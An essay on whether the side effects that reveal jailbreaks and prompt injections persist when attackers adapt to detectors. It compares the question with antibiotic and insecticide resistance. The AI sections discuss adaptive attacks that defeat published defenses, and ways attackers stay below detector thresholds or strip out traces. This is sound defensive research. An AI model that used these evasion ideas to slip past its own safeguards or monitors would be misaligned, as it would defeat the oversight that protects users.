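# Whether the side effects that reveal attacks on AI models last once attackers optimize against them

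## What the side effects of an attack are and what it means for them to last

An adversarial input is one designed to make an AI model give an output that the model's developers meant to prevent. These inputs often have side effects, which are changes that come with the attack but are not its purpose. For example, the input text may look unnatural, or the model may answer less well than usual. Defenders have built tests for these side effects to try to catch attacks. The tests stay useful only if the side effects remain after attackers try to remove them.

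### Altered images, aligned models and jailbreaks

The standard illustration is a photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed its pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice. An image classifier labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered version "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, according to *Convolutional neural networks*, a review for radiologists that reprints the picture. The two versions look the same to a viewer, so detecting the alteration requires measuring something the eye does not pick up. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe even this simple problem, resistance to small changes in an image, as largely unsolved.

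Attackers usually want something other than a wrong label from a language model, such as an answer to a harmful request. Developers first train the model to predict text, then train it further on example instructions and human ratings of its answers, so that it follows their rules and refuses harmful requests. A model trained this way is called aligned, and a jailbreak is an adversarial input that gets it to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reported that testers at the UK AI Security Institute could jailbreak every leading model they tried, although for some models the time this took had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months.

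Refusal training does not stop every attack, so developers also add detectors. A detector computes a score for each input, from the text or from what happens inside the model as it processes the text, and flags the input as an attack when the score passes a threshold. The score has to reflect some side effect of attacks, and the kind of side effect matters.

### Costs and traces

Some side effects harm the attacker whether or not anyone looks for them. One example is the jailbreak tax, the share of its normal accuracy that a model loses when it answers under a jailbreak. An attacker who wants a correct answer can get a wrong one as a result. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this tax for 28 jailbreaks.

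A trace is a measurable side effect that harms the attacker only if a defender measures it. For example, a prompt may contain a run of garbled characters that doesn't make the model's answer any worse. These characters don't harm the attacker until a defender installs a filter for garbled text. The same characters can also harm the attacker without a filter if they confuse the model.

Attackers have a reason from the start to reduce any side effect that makes an attack work less well. They can do this without knowing anything about defenses, by comparing results and keeping whatever works better. The more the side effect hurts the attack, the more they gain by removing it. If a side effect is only a trace that could reveal the attack, they have no such reason to remove it until a detector exists. Once a detector is in use, their incentive depends on how good it is. If it blocks nine attacks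 in ten, an attacker who removes the trace gets ten times as many through.

Early research on language models shows what attacks look like when attackers are under no pressure to hide side effects. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, did not try to keep their adversarial inputs meaningful, and noted that the inputs often would not be. They also pointed out that a user who jailbreaks a chatbot has no need to be stealthy. (Stealth can matter more in a prompt injection, where a third party plants instructions in material the model reads for someone else, such as an email.) Strange text in attacks from this period is weak evidence that attacks have to be strange, because nobody had a reason to write them otherwise.

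For a defender's purposes, a side effect lasts if it still accompanies successful attacks after capable people have tried to remove it. This is a matter of degree, because attackers may be able to remove the side effect without losing anything, or only by accepting a lower success rate or many more hours of work. In the second case the detector has still achieved something, as the move from ten minutes to seven hours did.

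### Why rare attacks are hard to flag

Two rates describe how well a detector works: the detection rate, which is the share of attacks it flags, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of harmless inputs it flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging an input raises both rates.

A false alarm rate of 1% sounds small. Suppose, though, that a service receives one million prompts, of which 100 are attacks, and that its detector has a detection rate of 90%. It flags 90 of the attacks and misses 10. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless prompts, which makes 9,999 false alarms. Someone who works through all 10,089 alarms will find one real attack for every 111 innocent users. If *p* is the share of inputs that are attacks, *D* the detection rate and *F* the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

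*pD* / (*pD* + (1 − *p*)*F*).

With *p* at one in ten thousand, the false alarm rate dominates the result:

| False alarm rate | False alarms per million prompts | Attacks flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 90 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 90 | 8.3% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 90 | 15.3% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 90 | 47.4% |

Stefan Axelsson made the same argument in 2000 about systems that monitor networks for intruders. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that most machine-learning systems for that job still had false alarm rates of around one in a hundred.

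Published tests of AI detectors tend to hide the problem because their test sets contain so many attacks. On a set that is half attacks, the detector with the 1% false alarm rate would be right in 98.9% of its alarms. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations of detectors for agents, which are language models that operate tools such as mail clients. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. The researchers then examined detectors at more realistic attack rates. One detector scored a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless session about 88% of the time, but with 2% of sessions under attack, it produced 12.2 false alarms for every true one. That ratio also varied considerably with the number of harmless sessions that resembled attacks, so a false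 alarm rate from one setting may not hold in another.

Much lower false alarm rates are possible. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's newer jailbreak classifiers refused 0.05% of production traffic, compared with 0.38% for the previous system. These figures count all refusals, including any of real attacks, so where attacks are rare, the false alarm rate can't be much higher than these figures. The burden of false alarms also depends on what happens after an alarm. In one version of Anthropic's system, a first classifier that used little compute passed about 10% of traffic to a more accurate one. That rate would be intolerable if every alarm led to a refusal, but it is acceptable when an alarm leads to a second check.

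Base rates affect whether side effects last, because an attacker does not have to erase a trace completely. A detector with a false alarm rate of 0.01% flags only the 100 oddest of roughly a million harmless prompts, so an attack passes once it scores as less odd than those. The defender could lower the threshold to catch it, but would then flag thousands more harmless users.

### Old attacks and adaptive attacks

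The easiest way to test a detector is to run it on attacks that existed before it did. A harder test is to let someone who knows how it works attack it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that comes after the defense is fully specified and uses knowledge of it. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) recommend assuming that the attacker knows everything except small secrets that the defender can easily replace, as cryptographers do with their keys. They call success against non-adaptive attacks "necessary but not sufficient".

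Testing a detector on old attacks provides almost no evidence about whether a side effect will last once attackers optimize against it. The people who made those attacks faced no such detector, so they had no reason to remove the side effect. A 99% detection rate on their attacks shows that the side effect was present, but not whether the attacks could have worked without it.

The gap between the two tests can be very large. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues ran adaptive attacks against 12 published defenses for language models. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defenses, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li tested models rather than detectors, and kept the scenarios, attackers and scoring the same throughout. Attacks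 succeeded 0–1% of the time on the first attempt and 8.3–19.0% of the time when the attacker had 15 rounds and could respond to what had failed. Some of that increase must come from having more tries, so it overstates the effect of adaptation.

A successful adaptive attack shows that attackers can remove the trace or get around the detector in some other way, but a failed one shows only that these particular attackers did not manage it, perhaps because they didn't try hard enough. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, defeated thirteen defenses whose own designers had already attempted adaptive tests. Many detectors never face even a weak adaptive test, so a detector with no known failure may just not have been seriously attacked. Of the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, one included adaptive attackers. *Adversarial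 Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) predicted that outsiders would re-test defenses for language models less often than they had for image classifiers, because the work takes far more resources.

The simpler test still has some value, because many real attackers copy old attacks and know nothing about the defense, and a detector that stops them is worth having. Researchers who run adaptive attacks may also have more knowledge and computing power than most criminals. Their results show which side effects attackers can remove, but give little indication of how soon anyone outside a laboratory will do so.

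### Why biology is a useful comparison

Detectors of attacks on AI models have a short history, and their makers often replace them before anyone learns how long they would have kept working. Resistance to drugs and pesticides is a similar problem with a much longer record. A mutation that makes a bacterium resistant to an antibiotic often also harms the bacterium, because it alters a part of the cell that the drug attacks and the cell needs. The resulting reduction in growth, survival or reproduction when the drug is absent is called the fitness cost.

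Biologists can measure this directly by growing a resistant strain together with an otherwise identical strain that lacks the mutation, without the drug, and counting which one becomes more common. *The fitness costs of antibiotic resistance mutations* (Melnyk, Wong and Kassen, 2014) combined 24 such studies covering 179 mutations. The average relative fitness was 0.88, which means the resistant strain doubled roughly 88 times for every 100 doublings of the strain without the mutation. Some mutations reduced fitness little or not at all. The analysis included only strains whose resistance came from a single mutation, so the average describes resistance soon after it appears, before compensatory mutations have had time to evolve. These are further mutations that reduce the loss of fitness without removing the resistance.

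Doctors and farmers have relied on resistance being a burden, much as AI defenders hope to rely on the side effects of attacks. If resistance is a burden, withdrawing the drug or switching to another pesticide should let susceptible strains take over again. The evidence for this burden is weaker for insects than for bacteria. In *Does resistance really carry a fitness cost?*, ffrench-Constant and Bass (2017) argue that theory predicts a disadvantage for resistant insects but that researchers have rarely shown one in the field, partly because few experiments compare suitably matched insects under natural conditions. So resistance often, but not always, begins as a burden.

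The comparison with resistant bacteria has limits. A fitness cost slows growth whether or not a biologist measures it, so the biological evidence applies most directly to side effects like worse answers from a jailbroken model, and less directly to odd text that only a filter would notice. Mutation is also random, whereas a human attacker can work out what revealed an attack and change exactly that. But bacteria have enormous populations and a great deal of time to evolve away a fitness cost, so when one persists, there is some reason to suspect that the resistance can't occur without it.

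### Three questions to ask of any side effect

*Does the attack or resistance need the side effect in order to work?* If an attacker hijacks an agent to send out money or data, the agent must use its tools to do so, and its log of tool calls will contain the theft however clever the attack is. That entry may still be of little use to a detector, since agents make payments and send emails all day for legitimate reasons. A defender needs a side effect that the attack cannot work without and that harmless inputs seldom produce.

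When a side effect makes an attack less useful, the pressure to remove it depends on how much the attacker loses. Someone who wants one short fact from a model may put up with clumsy answers that would ruin a longer project. When a side effect reveals an attack, the pressure depends on whether a detector is in use and whether attackers can tell that it is stopping them. A side effect may last for years only because nobody has had a reason to remove it, and in that case its survival is weak evidence that it will continue.

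*How many other ways can an attacker get the same result without the side effect?* A side effect that one method can't avoid may be absent from another. Researchers who attack models with altered images usually work within a strict limit on how much the image may change. Rando and colleagues point out that jailbreaks have no comparable limit, because the attacker may type anything and the model should not give a harmful answer to any input. Bacteria have fewer ways to resist an antibiotic, but the 179 resistance mutations that Melnyk and colleagues analyzed included 121 distinct ones, which reduced fitness by widely varying amounts. This question is the hardest to answer with confidence, because researchers can count only the methods already found.

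## Antibiotic-resistant bacteria that regained their growth

A resistance mutation often slows a bacterium's growth because it alters a part that the cell needs. A bacterium that repairs this damage while staying resistant is like an attacker who removes the side effects that reveal an attack on an AI model while keeping the attack effective. Bacteria can usually make such repairs in laboratory cultures, but the evidence from patients and from whole countries is more mixed.

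### How a resistance mutation slows growth

Streptomycin attaches to the ribosome, the structure that builds a cell's proteins, and stops it from working. Resistant bacteria often have a mutation in *rpsL*, a gene for one of the ribosome's proteins, and the altered protein keeps the drug from attaching. The altered ribosome also tends to build proteins more slowly, so the cell takes longer to divide. Andersson and Levin (1999) report that when these bacteria later regain their growth, their ribosomes work at or near normal speed again. This is good evidence that the bacteria had grown slowly because of their slower ribosomes.

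Rifampicin blocks RNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies genes into RNA so the cell can use them. Resistance usually comes from a mutation in *rpoB*, the gene for one part of this enzyme. According to *Expression Dysregulation as a Mediator of Fitness Costs in Antibiotic Resistance*, such mutations change which genes the cell copies and how much, so a single altered enzyme can disturb the whole cell.

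How much resistance reduces fitness depends heavily on the exact mutation. Andersson and Levin's review describes one change in *rpsL* that gives *Salmonella* high resistance to streptomycin with no measurable loss of fitness, while other changes at the same position in the protein slow growth severely. *The cost of antibiotic resistance depends on evolutionary history in Escherichia coli* compared two streptomycin resistance mutations in *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, and found that one reduced fitness by 11% on average and the other by 1%. The effect of rifampicin resistance varies even more, from no detectable loss of fitness to a relative fitness of about 0.2, according to the review *Rifampicin Resistance*.

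### How quickly a cost removes a resistant strain

The difference between 11% and 1% matters a great deal because costs compound. Let *w* be the relative fitness per generation, which is the factor by which the ratio of resistant to sensitive bacteria changes in each generation without the drug. If the two strains start in equal numbers, the resistant share after *t* generations is

*w*ᵗ / (1 + *w*ᵗ).

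At *w* = 0.90, the resistant strain falls from half the population to about 0.5% in 50 generations. At *w* = 0.99, it still makes up about 38% after 50 generations and needs roughly 500 to fall below 1%. *E. coli* can divide every 20 minutes in good conditions, so 50 generations take less than 17 hours. Even at *w* = 0.99, most of the resistant bacteria would therefore be gone within about a week if nothing else changed.

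(Published fitness figures do not all use this scale. The average of 0.88 that Melnyk and colleagues found compares numbers of doublings, and corresponds to about 0.92 per generation here.)

Bacteria can also become resistant by taking up a resistance gene from another bacterium, often on a plasmid, a small loop of DNA that passes between cells. Since the new gene typically adds an enzyme and leaves the existing ones alone, it should reduce fitness less than a mutation does. Vanacker, Lenuzza and Rasigade (2023), in *The fitness cost of horizontally transferred and mutational antimicrobial resistance*, tested this by combining 46 studies of 783 resistant *E. coli* strains. Each additional mutated gene reduced fitness by 3.7%, and each additional acquired gene by 1.1%. They also found signs of publication bias, so the exact percentages may be off. Vogwill and MacLean (2014), in *The genetic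 basis of the fitness costs of antimicrobial resistance*, also found that mutations reduced fitness more than plasmids on average, although a plasmid's effect grew with the number of drugs it protected against. The more recent *Ecology-based approach to predict no-effect antibiotic concentrations* assembled 220 measurements from 82 studies and found the same difference between mutations and plasmids.

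Some bacteria therefore avoid most of the slowdown in growth by becoming resistant in a different way, much as an attacker can switch to a jailbreak that never produced garbled text.

Melnyk and colleagues found that mutations that let bacteria tolerate higher drug doses also tended to reduce fitness more. But the level of resistance explained only 22.8% of the variation in fitness, and many mutations that gave strong resistance reduced fitness only slightly.

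### Resistant bacteria grown without the drug

In *Limits to compensatory adaptation and the persistence of antibiotic resistance*, MacLean and Vogwill (2014) describe a classic test by Schrag and Perrot of whether withdrawing a drug removes resistance to it. Schrag and Perrot started populations of *E. coli* from streptomycin-resistant cells and let them evolve without the antibiotic. The bacteria stayed resistant, contrary to the researchers' expectation, and recovered their growth through compensatory mutations.

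In these *E. coli* strains, the compensatory mutations were in *rpsD* and *rpsE*, the genes for two other ribosomal proteins. The original mutation still kept streptomycin from attaching, and the new ones made up for the damage the original had done to protein building. *Antibiotic resistance increases evolvability and maximizes opportunities across fitness landscapes*, a recent study, reports the same pattern. Its streptomycin-resistant bacteria quickly acquired mutations in the same two genes and gained 2–4% in fitness, while the dose of streptomycin needed to stop them did not change. Some of these mutations had not been reported before, so the list of known compensatory mutations was still incomplete almost thirty years after the first experiments.

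In a 1997 follow-up, Schrag, Perrot and Bruce Levin asked what would happen if an adapted strain got its original, sensitive gene back. Andersson and Levin explain that a cell can be at a substantial disadvantage if it returns to the sensitive gene after compensation, even though that gene makes the better ribosomal protein. The compensatory mutation corrects for an altered protein, so it becomes harmful once the normal protein is back. To return to where it started, an adapted strain would have to undo both changes.

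Researchers have since repeated the basic experiment with many species, including the bacteria that cause tuberculosis and pneumonia, and with antibiotics from at least eight classes. MacLean and Vogwill, who are sceptical about compensation outside the laboratory, report that the bacteria almost always stayed resistant.

### Why bacteria compensate more often than they revert

A bacterium could also regain its growth by reversing the resistance mutation, which is called reversion. This makes the cell fully fit but sensitive to the antibiotic again. Compensated bacteria often recover only partly, so it is surprising that they prevail over reverted ones. Levin, Perrot and Walker found two reasons for this in *Compensatory mutations, antibiotic resistance and the population genetics of adaptive evolution* (2000), using computer simulations, cultures of streptomycin-resistant *E. coli* and DNA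 sequencing.

Far more mutations can compensate for the growth lost to a resistance mutation than can reverse the mutation itself. Reversion normally requires one particular letter of DNA to change back. MacLean and Vogwill estimate that in a population of a million cells this happens about once in 10,000 generations. If 50 different mutations could each restore some growth, and each were as likely as the reversion, one of them would appear about every 200 generations. It would usually begin to spread long before any cell reverted.

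The other reason is that populations of bacteria repeatedly shrink to a small number of cells. In the laboratory, a researcher moves a small part of each culture into fresh medium and discards the rest. If 1% of the cells are transferred, a single revertant has a 1% chance of being among them, however fit it is. Each compensated cell has the same chance, but compensated cells arise much more often, so some of them get through. Levin and colleagues argue that bacteria living in people and animals routinely go through such bottlenecks.

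In the simulations in *Reversion is most likely under high mutation supply*, bacteria reverted most often when mutations were plentiful and compensatory mutations restored only part of their growth. Reversion was much rarer if even one available compensatory mutation could fully restore growth. *Reversing resistance* notes that reversion is also rarer when resistance depends on several mutations, since all of them would have to change back.

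How much resistance slows bacteria's growth affects whether they compensate for it. *The genomic basis of adaptation to the fitness cost of rifampicin resistance* found that, in rifampicin-resistant *Pseudomonas*, compensatory mutations took over only in strains whose growth had initially slowed a lot. Strains that had slowed only a little had little to gain from compensating. Attackers whose side effects barely affect their results should likewise have little to gain from removing them.

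The mathematics of rare mutations applies less well to attackers than to bacteria, because attackers can change an attack deliberately, but the number of possible repairs matters for both.

### Mice and laboratory medium

Growth in a flask is a narrow test of fitness, and a repair that works there may not work elsewhere. Björkman and colleagues showed this in 2000 with *Salmonella* resistant to streptomycin or to fusidic acid, another drug that blocks protein building. They let resistant strains evolve either in mice or in laboratory medium, and then looked for the mutations that had restored growth. Dan Andersson, one of the researchers, described the results to BioWorld:

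| Resistance | Evolved in mice | Evolved in laboratory medium |
|---|---|---|
| Streptomycin | A second change at the same position in the same gene; still resistant | Changes in genes for other ribosomal proteins; still resistant |
| Fusidic acid | The original mutation changed back; sensitive again | Further changes in the same gene; still resistant |

Bacteria resistant to fusidic acid kept their resistance in flasks but lost it in mice, so a researcher who used only one of these environments would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other. MacLean and Vogwill add that, in the same work, all the compensatory mutations restored growth better in the laboratory than in mice, including those that evolved in mice.

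Tests of AI attacks can go wrong in a similar way. An attack that someone has modified until it evades one detector on one model may still have side effects on a different model or in a real product, where nobody has checked for them. A side effect that looks permanent in one test may also disappear easily under other conditions.

### Tuberculosis in patients

The best evidence that compensation happens outside the laboratory comes from tuberculosis. In *The competitive cost of antibiotic resistance in Mycobacterium tuberculosis*, Gagneux, Long and colleagues (2006) grew rifampicin-resistant strains in competition with sensitive ones. Every resistant mutant they had produced in the laboratory was less fit than its sensitive parent, but some resistant strains taken from patients after long treatment had no disadvantage.

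This might have happened because patients' bacteria started with a resistance mutation that slowed their growth relatively little, or because they started with one that slowed it a lot and compensated for it later. Both seem to occur. Gagneux and colleagues found that the mutations that slowed growth little or not at all were the most common in patients, which fits the first explanation. *Rifampicin Resistance* reports that growth was generally less impaired the longer a resistant strain had been in the patient, which fits the second.

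Genome sequencing later identified likely compensatory mutations directly. These are in *rpoA* and *rpoC*, genes for other parts of the RNA polymerase that rifampicin targets, much as the compensatory mutations in *E. coli* affected other parts of the ribosome. In 2012 Comas, Borrell and colleagues studied bacterial samples, each grown from one patient, and found these mutations in more than 30% of the multidrug-resistant samples from the countries with the most multidrug-resistant tuberculosis. The share in a worldwide sample was about 20%.

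These figures also mean that most resistant isolates had no known compensatory mutation. Some may not have needed one because their resistance mutation barely slowed growth, and others may have had compensatory mutations that nobody has recognized yet. A recent study, *Limited contribution of compensatory mutations to MDR/RR-TB clustering in Hunan Province, China*, found likely compensatory mutations in 63 of 206 rifampicin-resistant isolates (30.6%). Of the 33 different mutations it found, six were previously unreported. As the title indicates, these mutations contributed little to clustering. Clusters are groups of patients with nearly identical bacteria, and they usually indicate recent spread from person to person. Regaining growth is evidently not the only thing that determines how well a resistant strain spreads.

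Tuberculosis may also be unusual. Treatment lasts for months, which gives resistant bacteria time to adapt and kills most of the sensitive bacteria that would otherwise compete with them. *Regulatory fine-tuning of mcr-1 increases bacterial fitness and stabilises antibiotic resistance* (2023) notes a lack of direct examples from other diseases of compensation maintaining resistance in patients. Its own example comes from farming, where changes in the regulation of *mcr-1*, a gene for resistance to the antibiotic colistin, made the bacteria that carry it fitter.

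### What happened when countries used less of a drug

Several countries have in effect run the Schrag and Perrot experiment on a national or regional scale. British doctors largely stopped prescribing sulphonamides, an old class of antibiotics, but Enne and colleagues reported in 2001 that resistance in *E. coli* had persisted. In Sweden, Sundqvist and colleagues (2010) studied a 24-month voluntary restriction on drugs containing trimethoprim, a common treatment for urinary infections. According to MacLean and Vogwill, both changes had little or no effect on resistance.

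Finland had a better result after it cut its use of macrolides, the class of antibiotics that includes erythromycin. Seppälä and colleagues (1997) followed *Streptococcus pyogenes*, which causes throat infections, after the cut. Its resistance to erythromycin declined steadily, as Dunai, Spohn and colleagues (2019) recount in *Rapid decline of bacterial drug-resistance in an antibiotic-free environment through phenotypic reversion*.

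In the British and Swedish cases, laboratory tests found that resistance did not reduce the bacteria's fitness. This could be because the bacteria had compensated for an earlier loss of fitness, or because resistance had little effect on fitness from the beginning. The second explanation is plausible for both drugs. Sulphonamide resistance in *E. coli* often comes from acquired genes, which tend to reduce fitness only slightly. For trimethoprim, bacteria with the resistance mutations that Melnyk and colleagues analyzed were, on average, slightly fitter than sensitive bacteria.

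A third explanation is co-selection. Strains that resisted sulphonamides or trimethoprim tended to resist the replacement drugs too, so each prescription of a replacement favoured the same strains and kept the old resistance gene in circulation. This can preserve a resistance gene even if it reduces the bacteria's fitness. Melnyk and colleagues consider co-selection and compensation the more likely reasons for persistent resistance overall, because mutations that didn't reduce fitness were uncommon in their data.

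Measured losses of fitness in resistant bacteria have sometimes predicted whether resistance would decline when doctors prescribed less of an antibiotic. Melnyk and colleagues cite two cases where they had found a significant loss and resistance did decline after prescriptions fell: penicillin in *Streptococcus pneumoniae* and quinolones in *E. coli*. They also cite a counterexample, a remote community where quinolone-resistant *E. coli* persisted although nobody there prescribed quinolones.

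### The case that compensation is limited

MacLean and Vogwill argue that laboratory experiments have made compensation look more powerful than it is. They collected evidence that resistance usually still makes bacteria less fit outside the laboratory. After patients took a macrolide, resistance in their streptococci rose sharply, then fell back to near its starting level within 12 months. In children who took amoxicillin, resistance in *Haemophilus* bacteria returned to its starting level within 12 weeks. Resistance in the United States rises and falls with the seasons, shortly after prescriptions do. In 12 of 13 studies that compared resistant and sensitive bacteria from the same setting, the resistant ones were less fit on average.

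The last of these is the most direct evidence, though the strains in those studies differed in more than their resistance. The other findings show that resistance declines, but it can decline for reasons other than slow growth, such as a patient picking up new, sensitive bacteria from other people.

Their explanation for the gap is that most laboratory experiments start with a single resistant cell, so there are no sensitive bacteria to compete with. In a patient, some sensitive bacteria nearly always survive treatment, either because the drug reaches them only in low doses or because they are dormant. The resistant strain then has to compensate before these survivors overtake it. A simple model, which uses the same compounding as the example above, gives the number of generations until sensitive bacteria make up half the population:

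| Relative fitness of the resistant strain | If 1% of survivors are sensitive | If one survivor in a million is sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 21 | 62 |
| 0.90 | 44 | 131 |
| 0.99 | 457 | 1,375 |

MacLean and Vogwill estimate that a resistance mutation reduces fitness by about 20% on average (the first row), which leaves very little time for a compensatory mutation to appear and spread. They warn that the model is rough because it leaves out compensation itself and how the drug acts in the body. The short time also depends on the reduction in fitness being large. With a 1% reduction, the resistant strain has hundreds of generations to adapt.

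This part of the argument doesn't transfer well to attacks on AI models, because harmless prompts don't crowd out jailbreaks the way sensitive bacteria crowd out resistant ones by taking food and space. An attacker whose method has a side effect that puts it at a disadvantage can keep working on the method for as long as they like.

Their other argument applies better to attacks on AI models. Compensation is often incomplete, and they suspect this is because compensatory mutations have harmful effects of their own. Many of these mutations alter essential genes, and they are harmful in bacteria that lack the resistance mutation. A repair may therefore reduce a side effect without removing it, or replace it with a different one. Tracy, McKaig and colleagues (2024) go further in *Reversion to sensitivity explains limited transmission of resistance in a hospital pathogen*. They attribute the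 limited spread of resistance between patients to bacteria that became sensitive again.

### When regaining growth meant losing resistance

Dunai and colleagues found that bacteria can lose resistance even in the laboratory, without sensitive competitors. Most earlier experiments had used bacteria with a single resistance mutation, whereas resistant bacteria from patients usually have several. The researchers began with 60 *E. coli* strains that had each evolved resistance to one of 12 antibiotics. Only 23 grew significantly more slowly than the original strain. These 23 had between 2 and 13 mutations each, and the researchers grew six populations from each of them without any antibiotic for 60 days, or about 480 generations.

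Of the 138 populations, 51% regained a significant amount of growth. The researchers tested these recovered lines against the drugs their ancestors had resisted. Resistance had declined in 54.8% of the 195 combinations of line and drug, and 64.7% of the lines had become more vulnerable to at least one drug. The team tested only lines that had started with impaired growth and then recovered, so these percentages are weak evidence about resistant bacteria that grew well from the start.

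Dunai and colleagues sequenced 15 recovered lines and found that none had reversed a resistance mutation. As in the earlier experiments, the bacteria had acquired new mutations elsewhere, but many of these removed the resistance along with the growth defect. The researchers call this phenotypic reversion, meaning that the bacteria become sensitive to the antibiotic again but keep the original resistance mutation.

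In one case the researchers traced in detail, a strain resistant to several drugs had a mutation in *marR*, a gene that normally restrains a set of defences, including pumps that push drugs out of the cell. The mutation apparently left these defences running all the time, which protected the cell from antibiotics but slowed its growth when there were none. During the 60 days, a second mutation appeared in the neighbouring stretch of DNA that controls *marR*. When the researchers put only this second mutation into the resistant strain, growth improved by 4.4%, drugs entered the cell more easily again, and the strain lost its resistance.

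Bacteria often lost resistance to tetracycline and doxycycline but generally kept resistance to kanamycin and tobramycin, which act on the ribosome much as streptomycin does. All five trimethoprim-resistant strains with a mutation in the drug's target also kept their resistance, as *E. coli* had done in Sweden.

The *marR* strain grew slowly for a different reason than the streptomycin-resistant strains. In those strains, an altered ribosomal protein kept streptomycin out and also happened to slow the ribosome, and a change to a different protein could restore the speed without letting the drug back in. In the *marR* strain, the overactive defences that protected the cell also slowed its growth, so the second mutation, which turned them down, would have left the cell exposed if the drug had still been present. Similarly, if an attack on an AI model worked through the same mechanism that produced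 its side effect, the attacker could not remove the side effect without losing the attack's effectiveness, and a detector for that side effect would have a much better chance of lasting.

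## Blowflies and mosquitoes that lost the costs of insecticide resistance

An Australian blowfly evolved to repair the damage from insecticide resistance within roughly ten years of becoming resistant, even though insects should be slower to do this than bacteria, which have shorter generations and much larger populations. In the process, the blowfly also lost a visible sign of resistance, although nothing had been selecting against that sign.

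### The blowfly and diazinon

The Australian sheep blowfly lays its eggs on living sheep, and its maggots feed on their flesh. Organophosphorus insecticides came into use in 1950, and farmers used one of them, diazinon, against the fly. A mutation in the gene for the enzyme esterase-3 made the flies resistant. According to ffrench-Constant and Bass, the mutation completely abolishes the enzyme's normal activity and so was unsurprisingly harmful. Yet McKenzie, Dearn and Whitten (1980), in *Genetic Basis of Resistance to Diazinon in Victorian Populations*, found that the resistant variant had almost entirely replaced the susceptible one in four areas of Victoria.

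McKenzie's group then compared resistant and susceptible flies from the field in surroundings free of diazinon. The two did about equally well, which could have meant that the resistance mutation had never harmed the flies. To test this, the researchers moved the resistance gene into flies whose other genes came from elsewhere. The usual way to do this is to mate resistant flies with a susceptible strain, then repeatedly mate the resistant offspring with that strain. Each cross halves the share of DNA from the field flies, except close to the resistance gene, so about 3% remains after five crosses. With the original combination of genes broken up, the resistant flies did worse than susceptible ones. The mutation was still harmful, and something else in the field flies' DNA had been making up for it.

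The researchers used further crosses to trace the effect to one region of the fly's third chromosome. They started cages with flies that each had one resistant and one susceptible copy of the resistance gene. If the two versions are equally good, a quarter of every later generation should have two susceptible copies. A rising share means that resistance puts flies at a disadvantage. The researchers compared cages whose flies had different pieces of the third chromosome from field flies to find which piece removed the disadvantage.

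Insect biologists call a gene of this kind a modifier, and it does the same job as a compensatory mutation in bacteria. One copy of the blowfly's modifier was enough to shorten the time resistant flies took to develop from egg to adult. It did not change how many eggs hatched or how many maggots survived. It also did not change the development time of susceptible flies, whereas many compensatory mutations harm bacteria that lack the resistance mutation.

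About 70% of overwintering larvae die, which makes winter an especially hard test. ffrench-Constant and Bass report that diazinon-resistant flies without the modifier were less likely to survive the winter than susceptible flies, and that the difference mostly disappeared when researchers put the modifier back.

Blowflies also became resistant to dieldrin, an older insecticide. That resistance harmed the flies too, most of all in winter, but no modifier for it appeared. Biologists think there was too little time for one, because farmers used dieldrin for only about two years, compared with ten for diazinon. The modifier for diazinon resistance may also have been helped by a lack of competition. Unlike resistant bacteria in a patient, resistant blowflies in Victoria had few susceptible rivals that could overtake them while farmers kept using diazinon. Like resistance to a long-used insecticide,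 a method of attacking AI models that people use for years has more opportunity to lose its side effects than one they soon abandon.

### The bristles that became symmetrical again

A fly has matching sets of bristles on its left and right sides. Small random differences between the sides, called fluctuating asymmetry, suggest that something disturbed the fly's development. Clarke and McKenzie reported in 1987 that resistant blowflies had less symmetrical bristles than susceptible ones, and that the difference disappeared in flies with the modifier. Freebairn, Yen and McKenzie reported in *Environmental and genetic effects on the asymmetry phenotype* (1996) that the total asymmetry of three sets of bristles was about 50% higher in resistant flies without the modifier than in either susceptible flies or resistant flies with it.

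The asymmetry was a trace that an observer could have used to detect resistance. It disappeared even though nobody was killing flies for being asymmetrical, because it had the same cause as the slow development, which did hurt the flies, and the modifier corrected both. An attacker might likewise remove a trace without knowing it exists, by making an attack work better. A trace is therefore safer for a defender to rely on if it doesn't share a cause with any problem the attacker would want to fix.

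The identity of the modifier is less certain than its effect. Davies, Game and colleagues (1996), in *Scalloped wings is the Lucilia cuprina Notch homologue*, proposed the gene *Scalloped wings* as a candidate. It is the blowfly's version of *Notch*, a gene that helps determine which type each cell in a developing fly becomes. Such a gene could plausibly affect both how fast the fly develops and how symmetrical it is. Chen, Newsome and colleagues (1998), in *Molecular characterization of the Notch homologue from the Australian sheep blowfly*, still treated the link as a hypothesis and sequenced the gene as a first step towards testing it. ffrench-Constant and Bass later counted this modifier as the only one in insects whose molecular basis was known.

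Bristle asymmetry would have been a poor way to detect resistance even before the modifier spread. Freebairn and colleagues found that susceptible flies also became more asymmetrical when they grew up at unusual temperatures or densities. Resistant flies without the modifier had about the same asymmetry in all these conditions, so stress would have made susceptible flies look more like them. An inspector who relied on asymmetry would have raised false alarms about susceptible flies from a hot or crowded site.

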